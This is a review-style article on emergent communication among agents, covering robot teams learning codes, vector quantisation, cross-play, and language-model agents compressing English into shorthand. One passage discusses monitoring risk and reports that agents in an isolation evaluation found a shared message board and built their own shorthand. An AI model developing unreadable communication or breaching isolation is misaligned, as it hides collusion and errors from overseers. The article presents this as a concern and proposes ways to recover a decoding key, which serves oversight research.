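An arm that cannot see the target could still infer it by watching where its partner pulls the bar. Chauhan and Bera therefore removed the bar's position, speed and tilt, and the partner's hand, from the arm's observations. The arm could sense only its own body, the time and any messages.

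The designed sender always sends the symbol for the correct target, and the receiver learns from reward what to do with it. The learned sender starts without a code. Both send one of four symbols (2 bits) per decision, which is enough to name the target. Chauhan and Bera also tested a silent channel and an "oracle" channel with no bit limit. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

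### Vector quantisation

The learned sender turns its continuous output into a symbol by vector quantisation. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, showed how to train this step inside a neural network, and used it to store images in about a fortieth of the bits. It works as follows with four symbols:

1. Sender and receiver hold the same list of four vectors, called a codebook. Suppose these are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).
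2. The sender's network outputs a vector $z$, say (0.8, 0.3).
3. The sender finds the nearest codebook vector, here $e = (1, 1)$, and sends its position in the list, which takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.
4. The receiver looks up that position and uses (1, 1) as the message.

Training uses the straight-through method, which here copies the receiver's gradient from $e$ to $z$. If the receiver would have done better with a lower second number, the sender's network lowers the second number of $z$. Once that number falls below zero, the nearest vector is (1, −1) and the symbol changes. Two extra losses keep $z$ and the codebook close together:

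$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \left\|\mathrm{sg}[z] - e\right\|^2 + \beta\left\|z - \mathrm{sg}[e]\right\|^2.$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the expression in its brackets as a constant, so the middle term moves the codebook vector towards the sender's output, and the last term moves the output towards the codebook vector. Van den Oord and colleagues used $\beta = 0.25$ and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well.

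The method often leaves much of the codebook unused, which *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) calls a persistent problem. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) measures codebook use by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the codes, which gives the number of codes effectively in use. Four equally common codes have a perplexity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of messages and the others 10% each, the perplexity is about 2.6.

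Chauhan and Bera measure each sender's communication by the symbols it could send, not by the measured entropy of its messages, because a sender that always sends the same symbol has zero entropy. Measuring entropy would therefore make a broken channel look as if it used no communication. Zhang's efficiency index had the same flaw. Canesse and colleagues also fix the communication budget in advance, but they count numbers instead of bits and compare only learned methods.

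### Success at an equal rate

The table gives the average success over 25 training runs per condition.

| Task | No bit limit | Designed, 2 bits | Learned, 2 bits | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical link | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Shared object | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigid handles | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With the shared object, the designed sender beat the learned one by 0.374 (95% interval ±0.125). The learned sender beat silence by 0.068 (±0.163), so its messages may have been useless. Most runs either solved the task or largely failed, which makes the averages hard to interpret. The average scores for the middle half of the runs were 1.000 for the designed sender, 0.482 for the learned one and 0.368 for silence.

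Two bits were enough, because the designed sender succeeded with them. Some of the learned sender's shortfall came from how it was trained. Chauhan and Bera also tested RIAL, which treats messages as actions. It scored 0.691 with the shared object, significantly better than silence, and closed nearly half of the gap between silence and the designed sender. The straight-through version of DIAL's unit scored only 0.486, although Vanneste's group had concluded that it was the only method that never failed. Learned messages therefore did no better than silence in two of the three learned channels tested on this task.

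A critic with access to both agents' information did not help either. Over 11 runs, the learned sender scored 0.531, which was 0.447 below the designed one. The method is still a form of PPO, and Chauhan and Bera did not try other families of optimisers or longer training runs.

Without messages, the vehicle never succeeded in the task without a physical link because it learned to stand still, although driving to any sector would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. Chauhan and Bera therefore wrote a script that drives to one sector and looks for the goal there, and it succeeded 24.2% of the time. They say there is no time to try a second sector, but by their figures the vehicle can travel 6.4 metres in an episode, and going from the centre to one sector and then the next takes only about 4.6 metres. Starting and turning may take up the difference, or a better script might exceed 24.2%.

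### Does physical contact replace messages?

Chauhan and Bera conclude that the value of a message depends on how strongly the robots are physically linked. With rigid handles, a robot can sense where its partner is heading, so a message would add no new information. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) uses this effect deliberately, with a robot that moves a shared load in ways that help it and a person agree on a path.

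Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception*, proved a related result for vehicles that pool their sensor data. If the team tolerates a loss of $\delta$ in the quality of its predictions, the fewest bits a message needs is

$$\mathrm{Rate}(\delta) = I(Y; X_s \mid X_r) - \delta,$$

where $Y$ is what the receiver has to work out, $X_s$ is what the sender observes and $X_r$ is what the receiver observes. The mutual information counts only what the sender can add to the receiver's own knowledge. In the four-sector task this is 2 bits at the start, because the vehicle knows nothing about the sector. If the handles reveal everything, it is zero.

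The experiments do not test this explanation directly. The humanoids succeeded 99.9% of the time without messages, so messages could barely have improved their score. The robot that saw the zone may have pulled the other along. The three tasks also differ in bodies, loads and tolerances, not only in physical contact. A better test would change only the contact or what the robots can sense of it. Rerunning the two-arm task with the bar visible to both arms would have done this, but Chauhan and Bera did not try it.

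### Starting with a trained receiver

A learned sender might fail because its channel cannot express a good protocol, because training never finds one, or because training finds one and then loses it. To tell these apart, Chauhan and Bera initialized new runs with the final networks from designed-sender runs. The receiver already knew how to act on a four-symbol code, but the sender had never learned to send because a script had chosen its symbols. The codebook was also new.

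With this warm start, success with the shared object rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The designed sender was still ahead by 0.079, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Once the agents had found a protocol, they kept it through further training.

The result fits the joint exploration problem that Eccles and colleagues described, in which neither agent has a reason to use the channel until the other does. But the warm start also passed on the critic and both arms' skill at gripping and lifting, and it doubled the total training by adding 15 million steps to the designed run's 15 million. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that this inflates the improvement. They still argue that the difficulty lies in finding a good protocol, since the channel could express one and training could maintain it.

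It is still unclear whether a longer search would have succeeded. Learned protocols can develop late. In one of these experiments, a learned channel used effectively one symbol for the first 2 million steps, and a success rate that looked stuck at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million. In the designed runs, where messages were informative from the start, 15 million steps were enough to learn to lift the bar, but an agent that must also invent a code may need more. Runs trained from scratch for 30 million steps would help separate the explanations, as would runs that start from the networks of a silent run, which have been trained on lifting but have never received a message.

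### What the best message encodes

Chauhan and Bera also proved that when bits are scarce, the best message depends on the receiver's advantage, which is how much better each possible action is than the receiver's average choice. The sender's observations matter only as far as they affect this advantage.

Suppose the observer sees which of four sectors the goal is in and whether the goal is red or blue. Describing both would take 3 bits, but the observer can send only 2. If it sends the sector, the vehicle always arrives. If it sends the colour and whether the goal is north or south, the message conveys just as much about what the observer sees, but the vehicle has to guess between east and west and arrives only half the time.

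Formally, let $H$ be everything the sender has seen and done, $M$ its message and $U$ any random numbers the agents share. Let $\Psi$ summarise what $H$ implies about the receiver's situation and about the value of each response the receiver could make. If the bit limit matters at that moment, an optimal message satisfies

$$I(H; M \mid \Psi, U) = 0,$$

so once we know $\Psi$, the message reveals nothing more about what the sender has seen. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the message did reveal more. The sender could then look only at $\Psi$ and draw a message at random from those it would normally send in that case. The receiver would do equally well, and the message would carry less information. The original message was therefore not optimal.

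In a small problem that Chauhan and Bera could solve exactly, the best code for reconstructing the sender's observation scored 0.906, while the best code for the task scored 1. Communication could add at most 0.20 to the score, so the reconstructing code lost 47% of the possible gain. The percentage depends on the problem, but by the theorem, reconstructing details the receiver doesn't need always wastes bits.

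A second theorem shows that the total loss from compression grows in proportion to the length of the task if errors in the agents' beliefs shrink quickly enough. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples the loss.

From the first theorem, Chauhan and Bera predicted that the learned messages in the four-sector task would follow the vehicle's steering and not the sector. To check, they recorded messages from all 25 runs and measured how much better one could guess each fact from the symbol than by always naming the most common answer:

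| Fact | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Goal's sector | 17.6 points |
| Direction the vehicle must steer | 16.7 points |
| Whether to turn left or right | 5.8 points |
| Distance to the goal | 2.1 points |
| Time elapsed | 1.1 points |
| Whether the vehicle already points at the goal | 0.3 points |

The learned messages encoded the sector and the steering direction about equally, so the prediction was only half right, although Chauhan and Bera call the result consistent with the theorem. The task is a poor test of the theorem because several different codes are optimal when there are enough bits to identify the sector. The designed sender sent only the sector and succeeded 99.9% of the time.

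### Strangers cannot read the code

Each pair of agents learned a code that worked, but the codes might not be the same. Cross-play tests this by pairing a sender from one training run with a receiver from another. If $J(i, j)$ is the success of sender $i$ with receiver $j$, the averages over $N$ runs are

$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(i,i), \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j).$$

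Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain that a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. Agents from different teams would also differ in their code, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences make cooperation harder. They trained agents for a cooperative card game with 11 variants of one program. Agents from different variants did about as well together (4.85 points) as agents from different runs of the same variant (4.89). The study covered only one game and one training method.

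In the four-sector task, Chauhan and Bera tried all 600 pairings of a sender and a receiver from different runs. Agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their training partner and 14.4% with a partner from another run. The second rate is lower than that of the script that drove to one sector without any message. If every run had given each sector its own symbol, agents from different runs would agree on a quarter of the sectors on average. The lower rate suggests that the receiver's errors went beyond choosing the wrong sector. Messages from an unfamiliar sender may have kept the vehicle from reaching any sector.

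Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, explain why independent runs produce different codes. If sending carries no penalty, swapping two symbols in both the sender's and the receiver's code leaves the reward unchanged, so training favours neither version. They found that independent pairs can arrive at the same code when some messages take more energy than others and some meanings are more common, because the best code then gives the lowest-energy message to the most common meaning. Chauhan and Bera's symbols carried no penalty and their targets were equally likely, so nothing favoured one code over another.

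Agents could also work out a code when they meet. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021), a teacher and a student looked at the same series of numbers while the teacher sent a symbol for each. The teacher then saw a number hidden from the student and had to name it. In training, the channel reshuffled the symbols before each game, so the student had to learn the code during the game. This improved performance with partners the agents had not trained with. The training method is a special case of the one in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which trains agents so that they cannot rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent options.

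If two codes differ only in which symbol stands for what, translating the symbols should fix the problem. A third theorem of Chauhan and Bera predicts that, under certain conditions, all the best protocols differ only by such a relabelling, though the translation may depend on the situation. They fitted a translation for each pair of runs. A single relabelling recovered 17.3% of the gap between self-play and cross-play, and a separate one for each of four kinds of situation recovered 14.7%. Even a shuffled relabelling, which should have been useless, recovered 8.6%. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained after the best relabelling they found.

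They blame the failure of the separate relabellings on a lack of data. Most episodes ended before reaching two of the four kinds of situation, which had on average about nine and two steps of data per pair. This explains why separate relabellings did worse than a single one, but the theorem may not apply to this task. It applies only when the bit limit is so tight that no protocol can do as well as one without a limit, and here the designed sender nearly matched the oracle.

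The codes from different runs also seem to differ by more than their labels. A lookup table fitted to one run's messages gave the right sector 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always choosing the most common one. The agents succeed 98% of the time, far more often than the table is right, so a symbol's meaning probably depends on where the vehicle is and what it is doing. On messages from other runs, the table was right 27.1% of the time, and 41.6% after relabelling, which is still below the 44.5% baseline.

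### A compressed codebook at an equal rate

Farooq and Iqbal, in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combine vector quantisation with an information penalty and gates. They report 181.8% better performance than agents that did not communicate, and 71.4% less bandwidth than agents that sent everything they saw. Performance improved by only about 10% over the agents that sent everything.

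Two of their other comparisons are more informative and suggest that much of the benefit came from choosing when to send messages. Agents that sent messages on a fixed schedule used 850 bits per episode, about as many as the full method's 800, but succeeded 26.5% of the time instead of 38.8%. Agents that used the same codebook but sent at random moments used 1,400 bits and succeeded 22.1% of the time. The statistics need checking, though, because the published averages and standard deviations over eight runs imply a $t$ value of about 23 for the comparison with no communication, not the reported 4.82.

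The entropy of the 4-bit messages was 3.1 bits, equivalent to using about 8.6 of the 16 codes equally often. Farooq and Iqbal report that codes 1 to 4 mostly concerned finding targets, 5 to 8 avoiding obstacles, 9 to 12 requests to coordinate and 13 to 16 status updates. Farooq and Iqbal presumably numbered the codes after grouping them, since nothing in the training gives neighbouring codes related meanings. They did not test whether replacing one code with another changed the receivers' behaviour. When the channel lost 20% of messages, the agents kept 85% of their performance.

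Chauhan and Bera rebuilt the method and five others for the four-sector task, with the same networks and bit budget as their own sender and 25 runs each:

| Learner | Success |
|---|---|
| RIAL | 0.998 |
| DIAL's unit, straight-through | 0.998 |
| DIAL's unit | 0.991 |
| Vector quantisation | 0.983 |
| Rewards for signalling and listening | 0.931 |
| Messages trained to reconstruct the sender's observation | 0.931 |
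| Vector quantisation with an information penalty | 0.930 |

Farooq and Iqbal's method scored lowest, significantly below plain vector quantisation, though all seven methods did far better than a vehicle without messages. The comparison does not reward their method for sending less often, because Chauhan and Bera count 2 bits for every decision whether or not the sender uses them. An information penalty can also add little when the channel already limits each message to four symbols. The penalty might still help agents find a code for the shared object, which plain vector quantisation failed to do, but Chauhan and Bera did not test it there. All their tasks use one simulator, with two robots, four hidden values and a channel that never damages a message, so the ranking may change with larger teams or noisy links.

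## Language-model agents that shorten their own messages

Chauhan and Bera's robots often failed because neither could use the channel until the other did. Agents built on large language models already share English, so they can communicate from the first message. But English is wordy, and agents under time pressure have a reason to shorten it. Several studies from 2026 examine when such agents move away from English, how short their messages become and who else can read them.

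These studies keep the models' weights fixed, so an agent can adapt only through its context, the text it reads before it replies. The context may include instructions, earlier messages and the agent's own notes. The agents' conventions build on what the model learned from human text, so this is not emergent communication in the strict sense.

### An alien patient and a doctor on the phone

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform of the same name for tasks that language-model agents can solve only by communicating. *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by Schmidt Sciences, whose pilot programme includes the project, describes the main task. A cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger beside it can observe the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. A doctor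 on the phone knows the medicine but relies on the stranger to report the symptoms and the effect of each treatment. The Veyru gets worse if the stranger and the doctor take too long to communicate.

The agents began in plain English and developed new vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds. In one example from the news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an instruction that began as a full English sentence had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later, and the other agent still understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide them. Agents also moved away from English in a second task, a "Spot the Differences" game.

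Five characters are more than enough to encode an instruction. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so there are $95^5 \approx 7.7$ billion five-character strings, enough to carry about 33 bits. Picking one of a thousand possible instructions takes only about 10 bits. Most of the saving in length probably comes from leaving out what the partner already knows, such as who the patient is and that the message is an instruction.

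Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that three things were essential for a new language to develop:

- **Pressure to be efficient.** Chaabouni's trained agents likewise sent long messages until the experimenters penalised length.
- **A debriefing between rounds, which they call a "postmortem".** Here the agents could agree on conventions. The trained agents in earlier sections had no such opportunity and had to find both halves of a code by trial and error.
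- **Strong models.** Only agents running on the most capable models invented languages.

Passing a language on was easier than inventing one. New agents learned it just from seeing it in use and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that could not have invented the language could still learn it. Chauhan and Bera's cross-play receivers did badly with unfamiliar codes, but they had no chance to learn those codes before the test. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which learners inherit what others worked out and build on it. Researchers had previously observed this only in humans.

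### A new language or coded English?

The languages were compositional and "morphologically productive", which means that agents could build new words from existing parts, as English speakers form "unfollow" from "follow". These properties don't show whether the result is a new language or a code for English. Suppose "gR2" means "give the red medicine twice" and "gB2" means the same for the blue medicine. A partner can work out "gB3" without having seen it, so the code is compositional and productive, but each part abbreviates an English word and the parts keep the English order. An outsider still could not read "gB3", so unreadable messages don't prove that agents have a new language.

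To test whether shortened messages are coded English or a new language, researchers could list what each part stands for, expand the messages into English and check whether the partner still responds in the same way. The agents are using coded English if a list of abbreviations is enough for the expansion, but "new language" is a better description if it also needs grammar rules that English lacks.

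Whether a key exists to decode the messages matters more to people supervising the agents. Schmidt Sciences points out that people now monitor agents largely by reading what they write. If the messages become unreadable, collusion and cheating are harder to detect, errors are harder to explain, and a person can't easily take over from one of the agents. The concern extends beyond laboratory games. In a security evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board and developed their own shorthand on it.

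The experiments also suggest two ways to recover a key. If agents settle their conventions in English during the debriefing, a complete log will contain much of the key. And if weaker models can learn a language by watching, a monitoring model may be able to learn it too. The monitor would also have to translate the messages, though, and an agent can act correctly on a message without being able to explain it accurately.

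### Shorthand selected for correct answers

In GlossoGen, the agents shortened their messages without instructions to do so. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, asked for short messages directly. They wanted to replace chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before it answers. Their program, CLSR, develops a collection of shorthands in these steps:

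1. A language model reads a few dozen questions with answers and invents a compact notation for solving such problems. The program stores each notation on a "card" that lists its symbols, grammar and rules of use.
2. The model answers a new group of questions in each notation.
3. The program keeps the answers that are correct and, among those, prefers the ones with the fewest tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.
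4. The model uses these answers to revise or combine the notations. The best cards pass unchanged into the next round.
5. The cycle repeats until results on separate validation questions stop improving.

The model chooses a notation for each new question. It can also answer in several notations and take a vote, or use several in sequence for a hard problem. On seven sets of questions, including mathematics and science, CLSR generated between a sixth and a third as many tokens as chain-of-thought, with about the same accuracy.

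The count includes everything the model writes but not the cards it has to read, so Pei and colleagues report a second measure that takes the cards into account. If a notation cuts an answer from 600 tokens to 150 but requires the model to read a 500-token card, the model handles 650 tokens in total, more than before. The answer may still arrive sooner, because models usually read much faster than they write, and a server can store a card that it uses repeatedly.

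Counting tokens makes more sense here than counting characters. A common English word is often a single token, while an unusual string such as "@D8fB" may take several, so a message that looks short may still use many tokens.

CLSR is less of a test of communication than GlossoGen. Its agents are separate runs of a language model, and each can see the whole question, so an agent that reads another's shorthand already has the information needed to solve the problem. In GlossoGen, the doctor needs to be told the stranger's symptoms. The saving in CLSR shows how briefly a model can reason, which may differ from how briefly two agents can inform each other.

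### Learning a code from one bit of feedback

Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, ran an experiment closer to the earlier ones. They used two models from different providers, since two copies of one model might understand each other only because they share weights. The sender saw a string of letters and described it with a fixed number of symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. The receiver had to pick the string from a set of candidates. The strings and messages used different, scrambled alphabets, so the sender could not copy the string. After each round, both agents learned only whether the choice was right.

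Each agent had its own prompt optimiser, in which another language model read the agent's scored rounds and proposed a new prompt. The new prompt replaced the old one if it scored better on a validation set. Each agent also saw its last 19 rounds.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 4 letters, 8 possible values each | 3 letters, 6 possible values each |
| Possible objects | 4,096 | 216 |
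| Message | 12 symbols | 8 symbols |
| Possible messages | 4,096 | 256 |
| Candidates | 8 | 20 |
| Success by guessing | 12.5% | 5% |

In the first game, the sender can give each letter its own block of three symbols. In one run, the sender encoded the object "zjvx" as "ggm mgm gmm mmm". Eight such blocks are enough to describe all 4,096 objects, and one successful round can reveal up to four of the blocks. The agents learned a shared code of this kind, and it worked better than a baseline without a codebook on objects they had never played. It still worked when the experimenters removed the record of past rounds, so the optimisers had written the code into the prompts.

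Blocks don't fit in the second game because three letters would need nine symbols and the message has only eight. The agents can instead treat the whole object as a number in base six. If the letters stand for the digits 3, 1 and 4, the number is $3 \times 36 + 1 \times 6 + 4 = 118$, which is 01110110 in binary. The receiver then has to calculate the letters from the number instead of looking up each one separately.

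In this game, the original system did little better than guessing. The sender struggled to stick to a rule that gave each object its own message, and the receiver saw too few successful examples to learn from. Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for using one message for several objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory and optimised the sender before the receiver. With these changes, the agents developed a working base-six code in some runs, but results varied between runs and with the model that rewrote the prompts.

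The changes address the same joint exploration problem that Eccles and colleagues studied. Much like their signalling objective, the penalty rewards the sender for an informative code before the receiver can read it. The receiver then learns from a sender that already has such a code. An advantage of the frozen models is that anyone can read the finished code in their prompts, whereas Chaabouni's group had to swap symbols between messages to find out how a trained code worked.

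### Notebooks and ambiguous codes

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, tested how an agent's memory affects the code that agents develop. The sender and the receiver both ran on gpt-5.4-mini and saw the same four candidates, drawn from eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The sender described the target with three symbols from an alphabet of three, which gives 27 possible messages. Both agents learned the true target after each round and saw their last 20 rounds. The prompts told them to develop consistent conventions, with distinct codes for distinct objects.

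The table shows averages over three runs for the last 50 of 200 rounds. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Memory beyond the last 20 rounds | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Objects that share a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table of successful conventions | 0.83 | 0.00 | 25% |
| None | 0.66 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words | 0.65 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private list of 10 entries | 0.53 | 0.18 | 63% |
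| Private list and a note on general rules | 0.46 | 0.12 | 46% |

The agents with the public table did best. Talebirad and colleagues leave them out of the discussion of structure because the program compiled the table and the agents only had to read it. The lists did badly because old and contradictory entries piled up. The extra note was supposed to record general insights, such as which symbol gives the colour, but by round 30 it had stopped changing and only repeated what was in the prompt.

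Agents without extra memory used ambiguous codes, but this matters less than one might expect from the 75%. Suppose each of four messages stood for two of the eight objects. The object sharing the target's message would be one of the other three candidates in 3 out of 7 rounds. A receiver that knew the code would have to guess between the two objects in those rounds, but would still be right 79% of the time overall.

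Talebirad and colleagues also varied the number of possible messages from 4 to 125. Results were especially unstable with eight messages, exactly enough for the eight objects, although an argument based on the information bottleneck predicted that structure would be best there. Agents with a notebook coordinated most reliably with 25 messages, reaching an accuracy of 0.87. Chaabouni's trained agents also needed more messages than there were objects. Agents without a notebook performed best with a moderate number of messages and worse with more, because 20 rounds were too few to keep track of a large code.

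Structure in these codes may come from the models' earlier training. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models first learned separate, unstructured vocabularies and then played a referential game with each other. About 70% of their interactions succeeded in the first round, against 25% for guessing. The later rise to about 75% was not statistically significant, but topographic similarity increased clearly over the rounds. The experimenters did nothing to encourage structure, and they suggest that language models may be biased towards it. This supports the objection by Bailey and colleagues that such models reveal little about how language could arise from nothing.

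### Which measures carry over, and what noise would do

Topographic similarity and mutual information need only a list of objects and messages, so researchers can use them on frozen models as easily as on trained ones. Talebirad's group used both, and Anand's group used the disentanglement scores of Chaabouni and colleagues. The positional score suits the first of Anand's games, where each block of symbols describes one letter. It would underrate a base-six code, which is just as systematic, because only the last binary digit depends on a single letter and each of the others depends on two or three. To compute any of these scores for the alien rescue, researchers would first have to list what the messages can be about.

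Tests of listening also work on language-model agents. The causal measure of Lowe and colleagues requires changing only the message, which is easy with a frozen model because an experimenter can rerun it on the same context. GlossoGen is well suited to this because it records everything and lets researchers replay an experiment. As in the matrix games, the replacement message should come from the same language.

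None of these experiments tested noise, and an unreliable channel is not among the conditions that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found essential. Noise would probably hurt shortened messages more than English ones. A reader can usually repair an English sentence with one wrong letter, but a wrong character in "@D8fB" might turn it into a different valid instruction. In the first of Anand's games, a code that uses all 4,096 messages leaves no invalid ones, so the receiver could not tell from the message alone that a symbol had changed.

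Software agents usually exchange text over links that deliver it intact, so damaged symbols are less of a problem for them than for Tung's scout. They are more likely to lose access to the rounds in which they established a convention. An agent that sees only its last 20 rounds has no record of a code word that last appeared 30 rounds ago, unless it wrote the meaning down.
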